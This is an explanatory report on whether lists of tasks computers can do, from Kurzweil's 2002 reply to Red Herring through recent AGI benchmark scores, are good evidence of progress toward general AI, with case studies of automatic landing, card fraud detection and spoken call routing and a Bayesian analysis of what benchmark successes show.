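# Counts of automated tasks as evidence of progress toward general AI

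## The argument from lists of automated tasks

Since the 1950s, computers have taken over one mental task after another, and people have often read the growing tally as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) is on its way to matching all the abilities of the human mind. In this report, a task count is any such tally offered as a measure of progress, whether of tasks, jobs, tests or famous unsolved problems.

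Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, gave a clear early example of this argument in September 2002. The business magazine *Red Herring* had run an article by Geoffrey James that called AI a "technological backwater". Kurzweil replied with an essay, *A Myopic Perspective on AI*, which listed work that AI programs were already doing, including routing email and telephone calls, reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), landing aircraft and catching credit card fraud. These were all examples of narrow AI, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. He argued that narrow systems were becoming less narrow and that the trend would culminate in "strong AI", his term for human-level machine intelligence.

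James wrote his article for investors. According to Techdirt's *AI Back In Fashion*, a blog post of August 26, 2002, he warned them that AI returns as the next big thing every few years and that money put into it would be wasted. Foresight Institute's *Red Herring slams hype in AI claims* records that he granted some progress with narrow applications but wrote that "there's been virtually no progress toward achieving generalized AI". He also attacked Kurzweil's expectation that engineers would achieve it by reverse engineering the brain, and cited the brain researcher William Greenough, who thought that people with such plans greatly underestimated the brain's complexity.

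Kurzweil had a reason to answer with a list. In *One Half of an Argument*, part of an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he had complained that "once an AI goal is achieved, it is no longer considered AI". If successes stop counting as AI once they are achieved, the field will look like a failure however well it does. It is fair to use a list to count them again, but the list doesn't show what the successes have in common or whether they lead toward general AI.

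### The premises

Kurzweil did not lay his argument out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Computer programs now perform many tasks that used to require human intelligence.
2. The number of such tasks keeps rising.
3. The programs are also becoming less narrow, so that a single program covers a wider range of tasks than its predecessors did.
4. Nothing will stop this widening before it reaches the range of tasks that people can do.
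5. Therefore machines will eventually have general intelligence.

Predicting when general AI will arrive requires a further premise about how fast the range of automated tasks is widening and how much wider it must become.

A list like Kurzweil's is direct evidence for premise 1, and a comparison with an older list would be evidence for premise 2. The argument depends most on premise 3, which the list supports much less. The task count is a thousand whether a thousand companies each write a program for one task or one company writes a single program that does all thousand, but the single program is far better evidence of movement toward general intelligence. Kurzweil evidently saw the need for premise 3, since he asserted it separately, but the entries on his list do not establish it.

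People draw three conclusions from such lists, and often slide from one to the next: that AI is useful, that the field has moved toward general AI, and that general AI (or danger from it) is near.

**AI is useful.** This follows almost directly from premise 1, provided that somebody wants the tasks done. The evidence for it in 2002 was good. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) had made much the same defence that May, arguing that AI research had produced "surprisingly useful and widespread" technologies even though nothing like a thinking computer was in sight. MIT Technology Review's *AI Reboots* (2002) reported that researchers were developing more useful applications than ever before. So Kurzweil had a sound reply to the charge of "technological backwater". His reply does not fully refute James's investment advice, since a technology can be widely used while the start-ups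 that sell it lose money.

**The field has moved toward general AI.** General AI here means one system that can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks people can. Evidence of movement toward it must show that single systems are gaining *generality*. Generality is how evenly a system's ability extends over different kinds of task, as distinct from its level of ability on any one task. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) by comparing pocket calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything.

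Another relevant kind of evidence is *transfer*, a system's use of what it learned on some tasks to do better on others. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which encoded the rules of human specialists, showed very little transfer. In MIT Technology Review's example, a program that was good at diagnosing human infections might diagnose leprosy in a tree that was losing its leaves.

According to the same article, researchers had mostly stopped aiming at general AI, and their lowered ambitions led to the run of successes. Douglas Lenat had spent 18 years building Cyc, a database of 1.37 million assertions meant to give computers common sense, and even he said that none of his work came from a desire to understand human cognition. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, complained that his colleagues preferred "building applications that can be sold, instead of machines that can understand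 stories". If that account is right, the 2002 list was getting longer partly because the field had turned to other goals, which makes it weaker evidence of progress toward general AI.

Some researchers objected to this turn at the time, and their objection popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought that projects such as chess programs had made their colleagues lose sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research then, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's work and points out that many of the "narrow" goals, including game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

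her point is a fair one. Narrow work can feed general AI, but to find out whether it did, one has to trace methods from one system into the next, which a count leaves out.

To conclude that general AI, or danger from it, is near, we would need to know how much remains to be done and how fast it is being done. A list of automated tasks gives neither, because it leaves out the tasks that remain. Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat a chess grandmaster within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions per second, which was not the method Simon had expected.

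Kurzweil didn't derive his own dates from the list of tasks, so the list could be accurate even if the dates are badly wrong, or vice versa. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the case for 2045 in his later book as an extrapolation from hardware (a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s) combined with a guess about how much computation it takes to disrupt human society.

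To be dangerous, a system needs still more, including *agency*, the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and correcting errors without step-by-step instruction. A program that scores card transactions for fraud has almost no agency, however well it scores them.

### Later forms of the count

Later writers kept the argument and changed the unit:

- Some count the share of paid human work that machines can do, as OpenAI does when its charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work".
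- Others count benchmarks passed, a benchmark being a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.
- Mathematics offers a tally of open problems that AI has solved.
- The most compact form is a percentage of the way to general AI: Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. A saturated benchmark adds one to the count of automated tasks but doesn't show how much more the systems could do.

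The newer counts involve very different machines from those of 2002. As of December 2026, a single model can hold a conversation, write software, browse the web, operate a computer and do research-level mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. It did worse on some tests of office and professional work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench. Also in September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence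 and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that Astra was then used to formalize and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinized when AGI Society wrote.

Premise 3 is therefore much better supported than when Kurzweil asserted it, since one system now accounts for many items on the list. The old difficulty hasn't gone away completely, though. AGI Society points out that the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different and stronger model, so it cannot be credited to Astra. Anyone who combines the achievements of several systems faces the same problem as with the thousand companies and their thousand programs.

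### What "general" means

With systems this capable, much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too, but neither gave a definition or a test.

Two earlier verdicts are more instructive because they came within weeks of each other and concerned the same generation of models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*

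Chen and his co-authors reached this conclusion by asking what we would require of a person. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where all four of them work, summarizes their standard as strong performance across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no individual human would meet all those requirements. They conclude that language models meet two tiers of evidence, ordinary conversation and expert problem solving. The models have not reached the remaining, superhuman tier of revolutionary discoveries, but few people have either. The paper also treats autonomy as separate from intelligence, which is a useful distinction because generality and agency do not always occur together.

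Hendrycks and colleagues also use a person as their standard, a "well-educated adult", but reach a different conclusion. They divide cognition into ten areas, drawn from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and give each area ten points. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that these systems fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires parity in every area, and their abilities are uneven. A long list of expert feats cannot make up for the zero. Under the standard of Chen and his co-authors it largely can, so the two groups could agree on every entry in a task count and still disagree about whether general AI exists.

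Some researchers reject human intelligence as the standard for generality. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that human generality is an illusion. His favourite example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He said that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange.

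LeCun and three co-authors answer that reply in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they say, because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

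The two sides are mostly describing different things. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun describes what it manages with the resources it has. The choice matters for task counts because it determines the total that automated tasks are measured against. Any list of automated tasks is a vanishingly small share of all computable tasks, so progress would never show on that measure. The range of human cognitive tasks also has vague boundaries, but a system could plausibly come to cover most of it.

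That is why this report defines general AI by the range of things people can do with their minds. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this inconsistent, because in their view the human range is not truly general. Their objection is to the word, and a machine that could do most of what people do with their minds would matter just as much under another name. They also distinguish definitions that require a system to do tasks out of the box from those that require it to be able to learn them. They prefer the second kind, because speed of adaptation can be measured, while the set of tasks to be done keeps growing. The definition used here accepts either. If a system fails at bookkeeping on Monday but has taught itself the job by Friday, it gets credit for bookkeeping, though a task count taken on Monday would have left that out.

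## How autoland, fraud detection and call routing worked

Automatic landing, card fraud detection and call routing are the best documented of the successes people listed around 2002. Their developers filed patents and wrote engineering reports, and regulators published the conditions for approval.

### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system, or autoland, lands an aircraft when the pilots may not be able to see the runway. Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit showed that this was feasible decades before Kurzweil wrote his list. According to McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, the unit needed only an extended version of a standard autopilot, an autothrottle to control engine power, and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground.

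For most of the approach, the aircraft follows the two radio beams of the instrument landing system (ILS), sent from transmitters beside the runway. One beam marks the runway's centreline and the other marks a glide path that slopes down at about three degrees. A receiver measures how far the aircraft is from each beam, and the autopilot steers to reduce the error. Close to the ground, the unit wanted more accurate guidance than the beams gave. *Blind Landing*, by Charnley, who ran the unit, describes how its system then switched to a magnetic cable on the ground and the radio altimeter.

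In the last few seconds, called the flare, the nose comes up and the descent slows. Lambregts and Hansen (1982), in *Method and apparatus for producing an aircraft flare path control signal*, a Boeing patent, give a rule that was then in wide use. With their example constants, it is:

sink rate (feet per second) = 0.205 × (height in feet + 12)

An aircraft flying at 125 knots down a three-degree glide path sinks at about 11 feet per second. The formula gives that value at a height of 42 feet, so the flare starts there. From then on, a computer compares the actual sink rate with the formula's value and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The aircraft reaches the runway about seven seconds later, sinking at 2.5 feet per second. The 12 in the formula ensures that it touches down. Without it, the target sink rate would shrink to zero at runway level and the aircraft would float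 just above the ground.

Engineers chose the constants by hand and changed the formula when they found a weakness. Nothing in the system learns. For example, under the rule above, a 15-knot change in ground speed moved the touchdown point by about 200 feet. Lambregts and Hansen fixed this by scaling the 0.205 constant in proportion to ground speed.

Changing winds cause more trouble. Muehter (1974), in *Improved Flare Law Study*, simulated the KC-135, a US Air Force tanker whose automatic flare also tied sink rate to height. In still air it touched down sinking at 2.0 feet per second. When a 20-knot headwind died away near the ground, it touched down at 4.2 feet per second, 840 feet from its usual spot. A dying tailwind moved the touchdown point 890 feet the other way. Because the flare rule ignored position along the runway, nothing brought the aircraft back to its intended path after the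 wind pushed it off. Muehter's alternative, which also used distance along the approach, cut the two shifts to 160 and 200 feet.

Equipment can also fail when the aircraft is too low for the pilots to take over safely. Designers therefore install several autopilot channels, and the system compares their outputs. A disagreement between two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault. With three, the system can ignore the one that disagrees with the other two and finish the landing.

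*Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out what a manufacturer can demonstrate to get an autoland system approved. The chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway can be at most one in a million. The same limit applies to touching down more than 2,700 feet past the start, and to having the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline of a runway 150 feet wide. The calculation has to cover the expected range of winds, aircraft weights and runway slopes. It also has to cover terrain such as a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway, because a radio altimeter measures the distance to whatever is underneath it.

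Computers could land aircraft as long as the runway had suitable transmitters, the wind was within limits and the crew was ready to abandon the approach.

### Card fraud detection

Card issuers used to look for fraud with simple conditions on a few database fields. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, a patent by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues that HNC Software filed in 1992, argues that such rules miss interactions between variables. For example, a large purchase may be normal near the cardholder's home but suspicious in another country. HNC instead used a neural network, a program that combines many inputs using numerical weights learned from examples, and sold its detector under the name Falcon. KDnuggets' *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (2014) dates the use of neural networks in fraud detection to 1993.

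The patent describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect two years of past transactions and a record of which accounts suffered fraud. Keep all the fraudulent accounts but only a random sample of the others, which are far more numerous.
2. Turn the raw records into variables that predict fraud better, including a profile of how each customer usually spends.
3. Train the network on these labelled cases, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.
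4. Give each new transaction a fraud score, with codes for the factors that contributed most to it. If the score is above a cutoff, pass the case to a human analyst, who can look through the account's last six months of transactions.
5. Monitor the results and build a new model when performance drops too far.

The choice of cutoff matters a great deal because fraud is rare. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes a detector that correctly classifies 99% of both legitimate and fraudulent transactions. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, about 9 of every 100 transactions it flags will be fraudulent. The table applies this example to a million transactions. It also includes a higher cutoff, with invented figures, at which the detector catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate transactions.

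| Per million transactions | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds caught | 990 | 800 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are fraud | 9% | 44% |

Which cutoff is better depends on the cost of checking an alarm and the cost of missing a fraud. At £5 per check, the lower cutoff is worth the extra checks only if the average missed fraud costs more than about £240. Overall accuracy is no guide, because a program that approved every transaction would be right 99.9% of the time without catching any fraud.

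A detector of this kind can find only fraud that resembles past cases, and criminals change their methods once they learn what gets caught. The labels are also unreliable because, as Bolton and Hand point out, fraud that nobody noticed is recorded as legitimate, and the next model is then trained on the wrong label.

### Spoken call routing

Kurzweil referred to the routing of emails and cell phone calls, which need not involve understanding speech. A network can deliver an email using its address, and connect a mobile call using the number dialled and the location of the phone. Working out what a caller wants by interpreting their words is much harder. AT&T's researchers worked on this in the 1990s, in a project named after its opening prompt, "How may I help you?"

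In *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues started from 10,000 recordings of callers speaking to human operators. People transcribed the recordings and labelled each with one of 14 call types or "other". The researchers used 8,000 for training and the rest for development and testing. Callers spoke for about five seconds on average, often in sentences like "I'm tryn'a call and I can't get it to go through".

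The system's speech recognizer turned the sound into its best guess at the words, using statistics about how speech sounds and which words tend to follow which. A classifier then searched that text for fragments associated with particular call types in the training data, such as "the area code for", and chose the type with the strongest evidence.

The recognizer's word accuracy was only about 50%. The system could still route calls because a single phrase, such as "my bill", is often enough to identify the right department. Success at routing calls was therefore weak evidence that the system could understand speech.

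If the evidence for every call type was weak, the system passed the call to a human. This created a trade-off like the one in fraud detection. Requiring stronger evidence reduced misunderstandings but sent people more calls that the system could have handled. *Vector-based Natural Language Call Routing* describes a router, built by Bell Labs for a financial services call centre, that could also ask the caller a question to choose between likely destinations.

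Routers also failed on requests that nobody had planned for. In the AT&T test, about 30% of callers' sentences contained at least one word missing from the system's 3,600-word vocabulary. Gorin, Wright and colleagues later tried the method on customer care calls, where people asked about bills and calling plans (*Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language*). Of these requests, 26% fitted none of the call types, compared with 12% for operator services, and another 12% involved several types. The new router still classified over 90% of calls correctly, but only at a setting where it wrongly rejected 30% of those it should have handled. According to Gorin, AT&T later deployed the service nationally for long-distance customer care.

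### What an engineer would have to rebuild

Suppose that an engineer in 2002 had wanted to use one of these systems for another's task.

Very little of the autoland system would have been useful for detecting fraud or routing calls. Its flare formula takes height, sink rate and ground speed as inputs, so it cannot process a purchase or a sentence. It also has no training procedure, so it could not have learned from labelled examples of fraud. An engineer might have reused the general practice of running redundant channels and comparing them.

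More of the fraud detector could have been reused. Its training code could in principle have been used to train a call sorter, but only after the engineer had added a speech recognizer, replaced the spending variables with words or phrases, collected thousands of labelled calls and provided an output for every call type. The engineer would also have had to discard the learned weights and the customer profiles. Converting the call router into a fraud detector would have been a similar job, with the engineer discarding the acoustic models and phrase statistics but keeping the idea of a classifier with a rejection threshold.

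Adapting the fraud detector or the call router to land an aircraft would have been a bigger change. Both classify one case at a time, while an autopilot's commands alter the measurements it receives a moment later, so small errors can build up. The engineer would have needed flight data or a simulator, a way to train a controller, and evidence that the controller met error limits of one in a million. By comparison, a fraud detector that flags 1% of legitimate transactions as fraud can be a commercial success.

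Fraud detection and call routing both used statistical learning from labelled data, and cheaper computing made it practical to train them on large collections of records or speech. Autoland came from control engineering and had little in common with the other two beyond electronics. Its flare formula needs only a few additions and multiplications, whereas HNC's preferred design for fraud detection ran on an IBM mainframe.

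Adapting a system to even a similar task took a lot of work. For customer care, AT&T's researchers kept their algorithms but had to define 19 new call types and label another 10,000 recordings. Fawcett and Provost used a method much like HNC's to detect mobile phone fraud. Their program measured how far each customer's behaviour departed from their usual pattern, and a neural network combined the measurements and raised an alarm. The method had proved useful for another kind of fraud, but the new detector still had to learn about phone calls.

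This bears on Kurzweil's claim that narrow systems were becoming less narrow. By 2002 there was good evidence that learning methods were general, since the same kinds of algorithm worked on card payments, phone fraud and speech. But the resulting systems were still narrow, and people had to transfer the methods from one task to the next.

### The three tasks today

General-purpose models have made the most difference to spoken call routing. A company can now give a model a plain-language list of its departments instead of 10,000 labelled recordings, and the model can route calls, clarify unclear requests, and often handle the matter itself. The email routing that Kurzweil mentioned has changed much less, because ordinary network software still delivers messages to their addresses.

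Dedicated models still score most card payments for fraud. Barclaycard alone handled about 350 million transactions a year when Bolton and Hand wrote. An issuer needs each score in a fraction of a second, and the useful information is mostly numbers about past spending, which a large language model would process slowly and at high cost. A language model is better suited to an analyst's work, such as reading through a flagged account and explaining what looks odd.

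Automatic landing still uses dedicated flight-control systems too. The FAA's basic criteria do not depend on how a manufacturer implements the system, so in principle a general model could qualify. But its developer would have to show that it met the same limits across all those winds, weights and runways. This would be hard for a model with billions of learned weights, and there is little reason to try when a short formula is enough.

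### Doing a task and building the tool

A general model can also contribute to a task without performing it. Given a table of past transactions with fraud labels, a current model can write a program that prepares the variables, trains a detector and picks a cutoff. The detector is as narrow as Falcon was, even though a general model wrote it. Card payments are then scored by the detector rather than by the general model.

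The model has done engineering, which is a different ability from flying. People often have only one of the two. Most pilots could not derive a flare formula, and many of the engineers who could derive one could not fly a plane safely.

Building a tool that does a task can be evidence of generality, and sometimes better evidence than doing the task itself. In the original systems, any general intelligence involved was the engineers'. They decided what to measure, what the labels should be, which errors were most serious and how to test the result. Boeing, HNC and AT&T each employed their own specialists to do this. If one model can do this work for landing, fraud and phone calls without retraining in between, its ability covers three quite different fields, even if each program it writes covers only one.

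The evidence is stronger when the model did more of the work itself. The flare formula has been in a public patent since 1982, so a model that writes it out may only be reproducing it from training data. It would be stronger evidence if the model identified, without a hint, that a fraud detector with 99.9% accuracy might be catching no fraud, or that its landing program had never been tested in a headwind that dies away. It also matters whether the program works when tested, and how much of the design was already in the request.

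A borderline case is a model that builds and runs a fraud detector, identifies changes in criminals' methods and repairs the detector to match, all without help. General AI, as defined earlier, includes systems that can learn to do a task, so it seems fair to say that this model can do fraud detection, just as an accountant who uses a spreadsheet can do accounts. If the bank's staff run and maintain the finished program themselves, the model should be credited only with the programming.

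## When a solved task is evidence of general ability

A general AI could handle most of the tasks on any list like Kurzweil's. People who cite such lists infer general ability from success at the tasks, which is much harder to justify.

### Affirming the consequent

The simplest version of the argument is:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass this test.
2. The system passed the test.
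3. Therefore the system has general intelligence.

Inferring that a system has general ability because it passed a test is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. The system may have passed for some other reason. Roitblat (2025) makes this a central complaint about AI benchmarks in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He points out that we can't tell who took the cookies from the fact that they're missing, and we likewise can't tell from a pass whether the test taker knew the answers or only had the answer key.

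One of his examples shows why the method matters. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners removed, which has 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A mathematician might notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing corners were the same colour, so no arrangement can work. Both would get full marks on a benchmark, but the mathematician can answer at once for a bigger board and use the same idea on many other tiling puzzles, while the computer would have to start its search again.

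Human help can also make a system look more general than it is. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two groups of six simple drawings and must find a feature that the first group has and the second lacks. Since the feature could be almost anything, the puzzles seem to require open-ended abstraction. In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well on them, but he first turned each puzzle into a choice between two images and trained the network on a million pictures built from 24 basic shapes. In Roitblat's view, most of the intelligence in the result was Kharagorgiev's. Engineers likewise supplied most of the intelligence in autoland and card fraud detection.

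Roitblat also rejects the idea of measuring generality by counting solved problems. A pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of them.

He is right that passing a test does not prove general intelligence, but he goes too far when he writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a success. Doctors infer diseases from symptoms, and the inference is useful even though it isn't deductively valid. If only one child was at home when the cookies disappeared, that child probably took them. To judge a piece of evidence, we need to ask how likely we would have been to see it if the conclusion were false.

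### How much a success should change our minds

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

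Suppose that a system is either general or narrow, and that a narrow system's developers engineered it for the tasks they expected people to test. The system passes ten familiar tasks. A general system would pass each with probability 1, and a narrow one with probability 0.9. If the narrow system's results are independent, it would pass all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The likelihood ratio in favor of the system being general is 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

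Suppose instead that the system passes a single unfamiliar task that nobody prepared it for. A general system would do this with probability 0.8 and a narrow one with probability 0.05, so the ratio is 16. Someone who initially gave the system a 5% chance of being general should raise that to 46% after this one task, compared with about 13% after the ten familiar tasks.

These probabilities are invented, and a real general system would sometimes fail familiar tasks too. If it passed each familiar task with probability 0.97, the ratio for all ten would drop from 2.9 to 2.1.

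It might seem that a long enough list would make up for the weakness of each item. If the results really were independent, 27 familiar tasks would be slightly better evidence than the one unfamiliar task. But successes often share a cause. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the narrow system's training covered all the familiar tasks, in which case it passes every one. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.8. Its chance of passing any single task is still 0.9, but the likelihood ratios are very different:

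| Familiar tasks passed | Ratio if results are independent | Ratio if they share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 2.0 |

With the shared cause, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because the narrow system passes every task half the time. After 30 tasks, more tasks of the same kind provide almost no further evidence, though each still raises the task count by one.

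### What makes a success more informative

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on who chose the tasks and when. Suppose a narrow system has a 10% chance of success at each of 100 independent tasks. It then has about a 55% chance of succeeding at ten or more. If its developers announce ten successes and leave out the other results, the likelihood ratio favoring a general system over a narrow one is at most 1.8. If they had instead named ten tasks in advance, a narrow system would have had a one in ten billion chance of passing them all. Kurzweil's list was of the first kind, because he picked tasks that computers could already do.

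Engineering for a particular task also lowers the ratio, because it makes a narrow system more likely to pass. Some of this work, such as writing prompts, is easy to overlook. Roitblat describes a study by Goh and colleagues (2024) that compared diagnosis by doctors, some of whom could consult a language model, with diagnosis by the model alone. The researchers had spent considerable time developing the prompt for the model alone, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the prompts. Contamination, where test items or close copies end up in the training data, has a similar effect, even when it is unintentional.

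The successes also need to come from one system. In the earlier example of a thousand companies with one program each, the success of 999 programs is no reason to think the last one is general. And if we already know that each company built its program for its own task, the list of solved tasks would look much the same whether or not anyone was close to building general AI.

Separate programs can still show that the field's *methods* are becoming more general, as the learning algorithms behind fraud detection and call routing did. But only someone who knows how the programs work can see this.

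### The first-step fallacy

So far the hypothesis has been that some existing system is general, but Kurzweil's conclusion was about the future. In his 2005 book, he predicted that "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" as researchers refined their methods, invented new algorithms and combined several methods in one design (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

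The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had objected to this kind of extrapolation in the 1960s. He called it the first-step fallacy, in which people take an early success as a first step and assume the remaining steps are of the same kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, took up the objection and compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and believing you will reach the sky if you keep going. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to calling the first monkey to climb a tree progress toward landing on the moon.

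The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the point again in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she described is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She applied this criticism to chess programs and to seemingly broader systems such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

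The objection is that early success is about equally likely whether a line of research leads to general AI or to a dead end. This is often true, but the comparisons to the sky and the moon assume that the research cannot reach its goal, which is what they are supposed to show. We know that no hill reaches the sky because we know how high hills are and what the sky is. Nobody had comparable knowledge of how far chess was from general intelligence, so the fallacy is a reason to doubt a confident prediction of success, but not to predict failure.

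The blog post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* gives two replies to Mitchell. One is that work on narrow tasks carries over to related problems. After researchers solved chess, they could apply the techniques to other problems that involve searching through possible moves, and the reviewer credits this for DeepMind's quick progress from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which learned several games without being given their rules. This is the better reply, because a method's success on problems it wasn't designed for is evidence about the method, just as passing an unfamiliar task is evidence about a system.

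The other reply is that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. The reviewer guesses that chess covers 0.001% of what a general intelligence should be able to do and GPT-3 covers 1%. On a scale of factors of ten, that puts GPT-3 three steps above chess and only two below full generality. But the percentages are guesses, and the comparison depends on each tenfold increase in coverage being about equally hard, which someone worried about the first-step fallacy would deny. The reviewer accepts that the fallacy is real and expects AI researchers to meet diminishing returns.

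### Could a half-built general AI fail every test?

Conversely, real progress toward general AI might not show up in a task count at all. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest how this could happen. They worked on OpenCog, a project to build general AI out of several interacting memory and learning systems.

Suppose that human-level AI needs ten components that depend heavily on one another. With all ten, the system matches a person. With eight it is severely impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore call this dependence cognitive synergy. Their stronger assumption, *tricky* cognitive synergy, is that for any given task, somebody can build a program that is much simpler than a system with six of these components and does the task much better. This might be true because a part that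 has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone.

If they are right, narrow programs will outperform half-built general AIs on every intermediate test. Passing a test could even be evidence *against* a system being a half-built general AI. If a half-built general AI has a 30% chance of passing and a purpose-built program has a 90% chance, a pass cuts the odds that the system is a half-built general AI rather than a purpose-built program by a factor of three.

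The problem arises with tests such as going into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, or learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each test, some researchers think that only a system well on its way to general AI could pass, while others expect a narrow program to pass. The only way to find out who is right is for many people to work hard on the test for a long time.

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, suggested in the comments that testers should also ask for a history of how the system learned its skills. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it had learned the earlier skills too. Goertzel replied that developers could fake this by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it gradually. Developers could fake a history they supply themselves, but faking learning would be much harder on tasks that an outsider chose after the system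 was finished.

Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they haven't proved anything. Anyone with an unimpressive prototype could also use their hypothesis to defend it, because a project that is two-thirds finished could look the same as one that will never work. They say, though, that they would welcome a good measure of partial progress.

The development of language models is mostly evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. These models became useful for a wide range of tasks while they still had serious gaps. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, yet it was good at mathematics and writing. The comparison is loose, because the ten areas on that scale are abilities, not components. General models have also overtaken purpose-built programs at spoken call routing, though not at scoring card payments or landing aircraft. Some other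 design for general AI might still show little ability until it was nearly complete, so a poor task count is weak evidence against an unfinished project of that kind.

### Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which challenged Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves argued that each is unlikely by 2045.

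Much of the argument is what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because we would also need to know how the parts work together.

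Allen's separate criticism of existing AI bears more directly on task counts. According to Ridley's newspaper column about the dispute, Allen called Watson's knowledge "brittle" and domain-specific. A brittle system works in the area it was built for but fails on related tasks just outside it.

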